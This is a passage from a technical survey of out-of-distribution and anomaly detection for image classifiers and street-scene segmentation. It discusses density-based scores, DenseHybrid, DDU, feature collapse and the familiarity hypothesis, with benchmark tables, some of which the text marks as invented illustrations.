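Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, combine a density with a learned probability that a pixel is unfamiliar. The density needs no flow, because they read it from the logits:

p(x) = (1/Z) × sum over classes c of exp(logit c)

Softmax gives the same output for the two cat pictures from the beginning, but the logs of these sums are 5.02 and −2.98, so the picture with negative logits has a much lower density.

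The constant Z makes the density integrate to one. Computing it would require a sum over all possible images, but it is the same for every pixel and so does not affect their ranking. It also drops out of training. DenseHybrid raises the log density of known pixels and lowers that of pasted pixels, and log Z cancels in the difference. A small extra layer learns P(unfamiliar) from the same pasted objects, which in the 2022 version come from ADE20K. The score is

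score = log P(unfamiliar) − log (sum over classes c of exp(logit c))

The extra layer was trained on only a limited set of pasted objects, so it may give any answer for something unlike all of them. The density, by contrast, tends to be low far from the known data, but it often stays high a little beyond the edge of that data, including for unknown objects that resemble known ones. The values below are invented.

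| Pixel | P(unfamiliar) | Log of unnormalised density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.01 | 10.0 | −14.6 |
| Road in deep shadow | 0.10 | 9.5 | −11.8 |
| Unknown object that resembles a known class | 0.90 | 10.5 | −10.6 |
| Unknown object unlike anything in training | 0.05 | 2.0 | −5.0 |

P(unfamiliar) alone ranks the shadowed road as less familiar than the last object, and the density alone ranks the object in the third row as the most familiar of all. A threshold of −11 on the combined score separates both objects from the road.

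In *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) work out when combining two scores helps. If the scores are on the same scale and have independent errors with mean squares e₁ and e₂, their average has a mean squared error of (e₁ + e₂) ÷ 4. The average is therefore more accurate than the better score as long as the worse score's mean squared error is less than three times as large. Correlated errors reduce the benefit, and the errors in their experiments were moderately correlated.

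In the 2022 tests, the density alone performed almost as well as the combination and much better than P(unfamiliar). On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP was 42.9% for P(unfamiliar), 60.5% for the density and 63.8% for the combination. The false-alarm rates were 42.1%, 7.4% and 6.1%, respectively.

The 2023 paper uses a flow again. It trains DenseHybrid on patches that the flow generates almost as in NFlowJS, on real objects, or on a mixture in which each patch comes from the flow with a fixed probability.

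### Detection and the cost to known classes

The table gives AP followed by the false-alarm rate, both in per cent. Its first three rows come from other groups' benchmark entries, and the segmentation networks differ between rows.

| Method | AnomalyTrack | ObstacleTrack | Lost & Found | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 28.0 / 72.1 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 1.8 / 44.9 | 12.9 / 39.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 / 87.0 | 20.9 / 13.1 | not reported | not reported |
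| Flow on pixel embeddings | 37.5 / 70.8 | 0.8 / 46.4 | 4.3 / 47.2 | 62.1 / 17.4 |
| NFlowJS | 56.9 / 34.7 | 85.5 / 0.4 | 39.4 / 9.0 | 52.1 / 15.4 |
| FlowEneDet | not reported | 73.7 / 1.0 | 50.2 / 5.2 | 61.1 / 32.0 |
| DenseHybrid | 78.0 / 9.8 | 87.1 / 0.2 | 43.9 / 6.2 | 72.3 / 5.5 |

The flow on pixel embeddings performs better than the Mahalanobis score on large objects but much worse on small ones, so a flow's density has no consistent advantage here either. The large improvements came from methods trained on some kind of negative example.

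These figures give more weight to nearby objects. In the Lost and Found images, 62.5% of the unknown pixels lie within 15 metres of the camera. NFlowJS's false-alarm rate rose from 0.7% at 5 to 10 metres to 8.8% at 45 to 50 metres, where a fast car would most need the warning.

Retraining for DenseHybrid lowered ordinary mIoU on Cityscapes by only 0.4 points, but this metric ignores errors that the detector causes on known classes. Grcić and colleagues therefore introduced open-mIoU, which counts them. They set the threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels and label every flagged pixel "unknown". A flagged car pixel then counts as a missed car pixel, and an unknown pixel labelled road counts as a false positive for road. With a perfect detector, open-mIoU would equal ordinary mIoU.

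On StreetHazards, DenseHybrid had an ordinary mIoU of 63.0% and an open-mIoU of 45.8%, compared with 65.0% and 35.1% for softmax. DenseHybrid was thus slightly worse at labelling known classes when it could not reject anything, but much better when the score included unknown objects. Its open-mIoU was still 17 points below its ordinary mIoU because it detected unknown objects imperfectly.

A better AP does not guarantee a better open-mIoU. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2023) repeated the StreetHazards test with a small network fast enough for live video.

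| Training | AP | Ordinary mIoU | Open-mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFlowJS | 12.1 | 60.3 | 42.9 |
| DenseHybrid, patches from a flow | 16.7 | 56.8 | 37.9 |
| DenseHybrid, real objects | 23.8 | 57.5 | 37.6 |
| DenseHybrid, real objects, density only in the score | 24.6 | 58.5 | 44.3 |

With patches generated by a flow, DenseHybrid detected unknown pixels better than NFlowJS, but its open-mIoU was five points lower. The best system used the density to score pixels but left it out of the training loss. Delić and colleagues conclude that the network was too small to learn both tasks at once. They also found that real objects still gave a clearly higher AP than generated ones on these street scenes.

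### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have far surpassed these scores, mostly by using large pretrained models. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.9% on AnomalyTrack, compared with DenseHybrid's 78.0% and 9.8%. Its method needs no retraining, and on Fishyscapes Lost & Found it has a higher AP than all the methods it was compared with that trained on sample unknowns. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also uses a model of images and text, and improves AP on AnomalyTrack by 6.4 points over the segmentation method it extends.

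Current methods vary widely in performance on RoadAnomaly, a 60-image forerunner of SegmentMeIfYouCan. In the ranking in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), OodDINO leads with an AP of 95.2%, while the paper's own method, which needs no training, reaches 50.0%.

Flows remain competitive when they work on embeddings from such models. *SAFe* set the state of the art on ObstacleTrack in September 2026. It fits three flows to features from two frozen DINOv3 encoders, a transformer and a convolutional network that preserves more local detail. Each flow takes the class as an input, so Bayes' rule can turn its densities into both a label and an overall density for each position. Unlike several recent competing methods, *SAFe* trains without examples of unknown objects.

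The flows treat every position separately, so the raw scores are patchy. *SAFe* smooths them by averaging the scores within each object outline drawn by SAM3, a pretrained model. It also uses SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest score in the image. This removes false alarms such as a drawing on the road, but it could also hide a real obstacle that SAM3 mistakes for part of the road. Because the new encoders and SAM3 both contribute to the results, we can't tell from the benchmark ranking how much of the success is due to the flows.

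Some published false-alarm rates also cover only part of the image. ObstacleTrack and SegmentMeIfYouCan's version of Lost and Found score only the pixels on the driving surface, so false alarms on trees and buildings don't affect the rate. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) evaluates every pixel of the Lost and Found images, which is closer to what a car's vision system has to process.

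## Why are some unknown classes missed?

A density model receives only embeddings, so two images with the same embedding get the same score. Suppose a classifier learns to tell horses from cows, and its encoder records just two traits, horns and a mane. Cows land near (1, 0) and horses near (0, 1). Zebras, an unknown class here, have manes and no horns, so they also land near (0, 1). Stripes would distinguish them from horses, but the encoder doesn't record stripes because they don't help separate horses from cows. A Gaussian, a nearest-neighbour score and a flow will all give a zebra a score typical of a horse.

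*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives this failure, known as feature collapse, as one reason earlier density methods did poorly. Density estimation also cannot detect an input that someone has deliberately designed to have an ordinary embedding.

### Keeping different images apart

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) tries to prevent collapse while the encoder f is still in training. It aims to keep distances between embeddings roughly in proportion to distances between images:

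K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

Density-Softmax aims for this kind of upper limit, and the lower limit stops different images from sharing an embedding. DDU encourages both limits by combining residual blocks with spectral normalisation, as Cao and Zhang later did in their hybrid model.

After training, DDU fits a mixture of one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, to the embeddings. This takes one pass through the training images and needs no unknown ones. For a new image, DDU computes the density under this mixture and the entropy of the softmax probabilities p_c:

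entropy = − (sum over classes c of p_c log p_c)

Low density means the image is unfamiliar and its label is unreliable. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the image is clear or ambiguous. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and log 3, or 1.10, when three classes are equally likely.

Entropy cannot measure both how ambiguous an image is between known classes and how unfamiliar it is. The two cat pictures at the start have the same softmax probabilities, so both have an entropy of 0.13, even though the second is less familiar. Mukhoti and colleagues give a more general argument using ensembles. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the average entropy of its members plus a term for their disagreement. If two images have the same total but the members disagree more about one of them, the members must on average be more certain about that one. A single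 network can therefore be more confident about the less familiar image.

### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar clothing

To test this division of labour, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificial digits with several plausible labels to MNIST. They used clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the unknown images. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the entropies of the clothing images ranged from low to high. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a similar overlap for a network with dropout, where some clothing gets low entropy and some digits get high entropy.

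Density separated digits from clothing on a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. On LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

A second experiment used density to choose which images a person should label next. The pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, which are of little use for training. Training began with 20 labelled images and added five at a time. Accuracy reached 70% after 240 images when density guided the choice, but never rose much above 50% with softmax entropy, because choosing by entropy favours ambiguous digits.

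The standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, and the gains on them are smaller. The table gives results in per cent for a Wide ResNet-28-10 with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The last three columns are AUROCs.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 96.0 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
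| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matches the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation and no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the unknown set, a ResNet-50 reached 59.4% with DDU and 50.7% with softmax entropy. Even 59.4% is too low to be of much use, and a VGG-16 with DDU reached only 51.7%.

### Does the constraint matter?

Mukhoti and colleagues take the weak VGG-16 results as support for the constraint. But VGG-16 lacks both residual connections and spectral normalisation, so the comparison cannot show which of the two helps.

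Later tests suggest that spectral normalisation contributes little. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. AUROC was 88.4% in both cases on CIFAR-100, and 94.1% with normalisation and 94.5% without on SVHN. According to the same paper, DDU's own ablations also found little difference. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied DDU to recordings of brain activity. Normalising all the convolutional layers instead of just one had no significant effect on detection, although normalising one might be enough to get any benefit.

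The idea came from SNGP, a method introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). That paper left open whether preserving distances explains the method's success. SNGP's convolutional layers worked best with a looser limit than the theory allows.

The constraint may also help little, because adding zebra stripes to a photo of a horse may change the pixels less than photographing the horse from the other side. The lower limit then stops the zebra from having exactly the same embedding as that horse, but doesn't keep it out of the region where horses lie.

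Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that single-network methods of this kind detect out-of-distribution images well, but their uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated when the images change gradually.

The opposite approach is to make the known classes more compact. Long training already does this to some extent through neural collapse, in which each class's embeddings converge on their mean. The means of ten classes span only nine dimensions, so little variation remains in the other directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe form of this collapse in networks trained on a single kind of image.

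*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that adding a loss that pulls images towards their class centre harms detection. Its best results came from using the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features from several layers, without that loss. Cook and colleagues had found that flows detect Textures better on encoders whose classes form tight clusters. Both findings can hold, because forcing classes to be compact can erase the directions in which unknown images differ from known ones.

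### Missing information or a poor score?

When a detector misses an unknown class, either the embedding lacks the necessary information or the detector fails to use it. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) uses three measurements to separate these causes.

1. Train an encoder on the known classes and apply an ordinary score, such as the largest logit.
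2. Keep that encoder, but train a random forest to separate embeddings of known and unknown classes. This detector is an "oracle" because it learns from labelled examples of the unknown classes, which a real system would not have.
3. Train the encoder on the unknown classes too, and fit the oracle detector again.

The gain from step 1 to step 2 estimates how much information the score does not use, and the gain from step 2 to step 3 estimates how much the encoder discarded. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ResNet-34 encoders, some of which also learned to reconstruct their input.

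| Known and unknown classes | Encoder training | Largest logit | Oracle detector | Oracle detector and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 from CIFAR-10 | Classification | 77.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| 6 and 4 from CIFAR-10 | Classification and reconstruction | 78.7 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| 80 and 20 from CIFAR-100 | Classification | 71.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 |
| 80 and 20 from CIFAR-100 | Classification and reconstruction | 72.4 | 82.8 | 85.7 |

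On CIFAR-10, reconstruction added almost 8 points of usable information but improved detection with the largest logit by only 1 point. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around an embedding with that around its neighbours, did worse than guessing on the classification encoders for both datasets.

Garrepalli concludes that better scores offer more room for improvement than better embeddings, at least with few known classes. But a score fitted without the unknown classes cannot use all the information that the oracle uses. In an invented example, embeddings along some direction follow a Gaussian with variance 1, with mean 0 for known classes and mean 1 for unknown ones. An oracle learns to reject high values and reaches an AUROC of 76%. A perfect density model of the known classes rejects high and low values equally and reaches only 64%, so a more flexible flow could not close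 the gap.

The encoders were also weak by current standards. The best labelled 88% of known images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 58% on CIFAR-100, so the breakdown of losses might differ with stronger encoders.

### Training on one kind of image

Some encoders discard information that would reveal even unknown classes very different from the training data. If every training image shows colon tissue, the features that mark an image as tissue don't help to tell one tissue class from another. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that an encoder that keeps only the information needed for its labels discards all such features. Their example is a network that classifies the purple cartoon character Barney as a dinosaur because colour never mattered in training.

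They tested this on 11 specialised datasets, including satellite images, leaf diseases and playing cards. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset as near unknowns and used other kinds of image, such as digits and photographs of places, as far unknowns. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, averaged over ten of the datasets.

| Score | Held-out classes | Other kinds of image |
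|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The filter in the last row measures the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image in a frozen DINOv2 embedding, and rejects the new image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training images. Images that pass then get a nearest-neighbour score on the fine-tuned ResNet. This nearly solves the far case but does not help in the near case, where every method accepts at least about 60% of unknown images.

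Real encoders keep some of the information that, according to the theorem, an ideal encoder would lose. On the colon dataset, the energy score accepted 70.7% of far unknowns, while the Mahalanobis score accepted 12.5% on the same network. Much of the information missing from the logits was therefore still in the embedding. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure this information directly.

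### A well-trained classifier as a detector

A classifier that separates the known classes better also tends to detect unknown ones better. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC across the standard benchmarks and three methods. Among ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for near unknowns and 0.63 for far ones. A vision transformer detected unknowns better than expected from its accuracy, but its pretraining data had included the unknown classes.

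They then improved the ordinary softmax classifier by training it for longer, with stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the largest logit, which keeps the overall level of the scores. For the two cat pictures, the largest logits are 5 and −3. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

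| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as first reported | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| Softmax, better training | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Largest logit, better training | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

Most of the gain comes from training. Scoring images by their largest logit also beat OpenHybrid's reported results on four of the six standard benchmarks. When Vaze and colleagues trained OpenHybrid themselves, it fell well short of its reported results, probably because the original training used ten times as many epochs and batches ten times as large.

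This weakens much of the early evidence for density methods. When a flow beats an old softmax baseline by 25 points, most of the gain may come from a better-trained encoder. A fair test compares the flow with the largest logit of an equally accurate classifier, preferably the one the flow uses.

Vaze and colleagues also found that the unknown classes' similarity to the known ones affects detection much more than their number does. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while choosing classes closer to the known ones lowered it by five or six. Openness depends only on the number of classes, so it doesn't capture the larger effect. On birds, using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 88.3% for easy unknown species and 79.3% for hard ones.

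### Absent features and new features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) explains why a score as simple as the largest logit works. Many numbers in an embedding measure how strongly a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present. A class's logit is a weighted sum of these numbers. An unknown object contains fewer of the patterns, so all its logits tend to be low. On this account, the largest logit detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

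Activation counts support this. On a six-class CIFAR-10 split, images from known classes had about ten features with an activation above 1, and images from unknown classes had about six.

Dietterich and Guyer then checked whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. They blurred the object in each known photograph and recorded which features changed. For the unknown image with the lowest top logit, the features tied to the object reduced the logit by 7.5 compared with a typical known image. Of this, 6.2 came from weaker responses in features that normally indicate the object's presence.

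The hypothesis also led to three predictions, and all of them held.

- **Hidden objects look unknown.** Blurring the known objects cut AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Extra training classes help.** With ten known and ten unknown CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score used only the ten known logits.
- **The largest logit beats the Mahalanobis score.** On near unknowns for ImageNet, the AUROCs were 73.2% and 51.5%.

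The third result supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to. Images with few active features have short embeddings, and Müller and Hein later found that the plain Mahalanobis score handles these badly. Normalising the lengths usually improves that score, even though it removes the length information that the largest logit uses. The direction of an embedding must therefore also carry information about unknown classes. The hypothesis explains the largest logit's performance well, but it only partly explains that of density scores.

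If no feature responds to stripes, neither the logits nor the density will reflect them, so both kinds of score may miss an unknown class that differs from a known one only in its stripes. A photograph that shows a horse beside an unknown animal may also pass as known, because the horse activates all the usual features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in the image first and scoring each one separately.

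### Species from the same genus

Close relatives of a known class have nearly all its familiar features, so the classifier confidently gives a new species the name of a similar one. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species, so that the networks could not have seen the unknown classes in pretraining. The table gives the AUROC (%) of ensembles of five networks on unknown species from the same genus as a known one.

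| Score | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| Disagreement between the networks | 67.0 | 74.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.1 | 72.6 |

The nearest-neighbour score, the only one of the three that estimates density, did worst. It also did worst on plants and fungi, the most distant unknowns, where the disagreement score did best.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that some of these errors are unavoidable. A bird of a known species in an odd pose can lie far from the training embeddings, while a new species can lie among them, so distance doesn't reliably indicate novelty. They find that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch. Their argument rules out perfect detection, but it doesn't determine the error rate, which depends heavily on the choice of encoder.

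Lang and colleagues added layers that predict the genus, family and order of each image, and trained the encoder to make those predictions fail. This encourages the encoder to rely on traits specific to each species. For birds from the same genus, AUROC rose from 70.1% to 72.7% with the largest logit and from 64.1% to 67.8% with nearest neighbours, while accuracy on known species hardly changed. With a stronger penalty, detection continued to improve for a while as accuracy fell, so detection can improve without higher accuracy. However, the same training made distant unknowns harder to detect.
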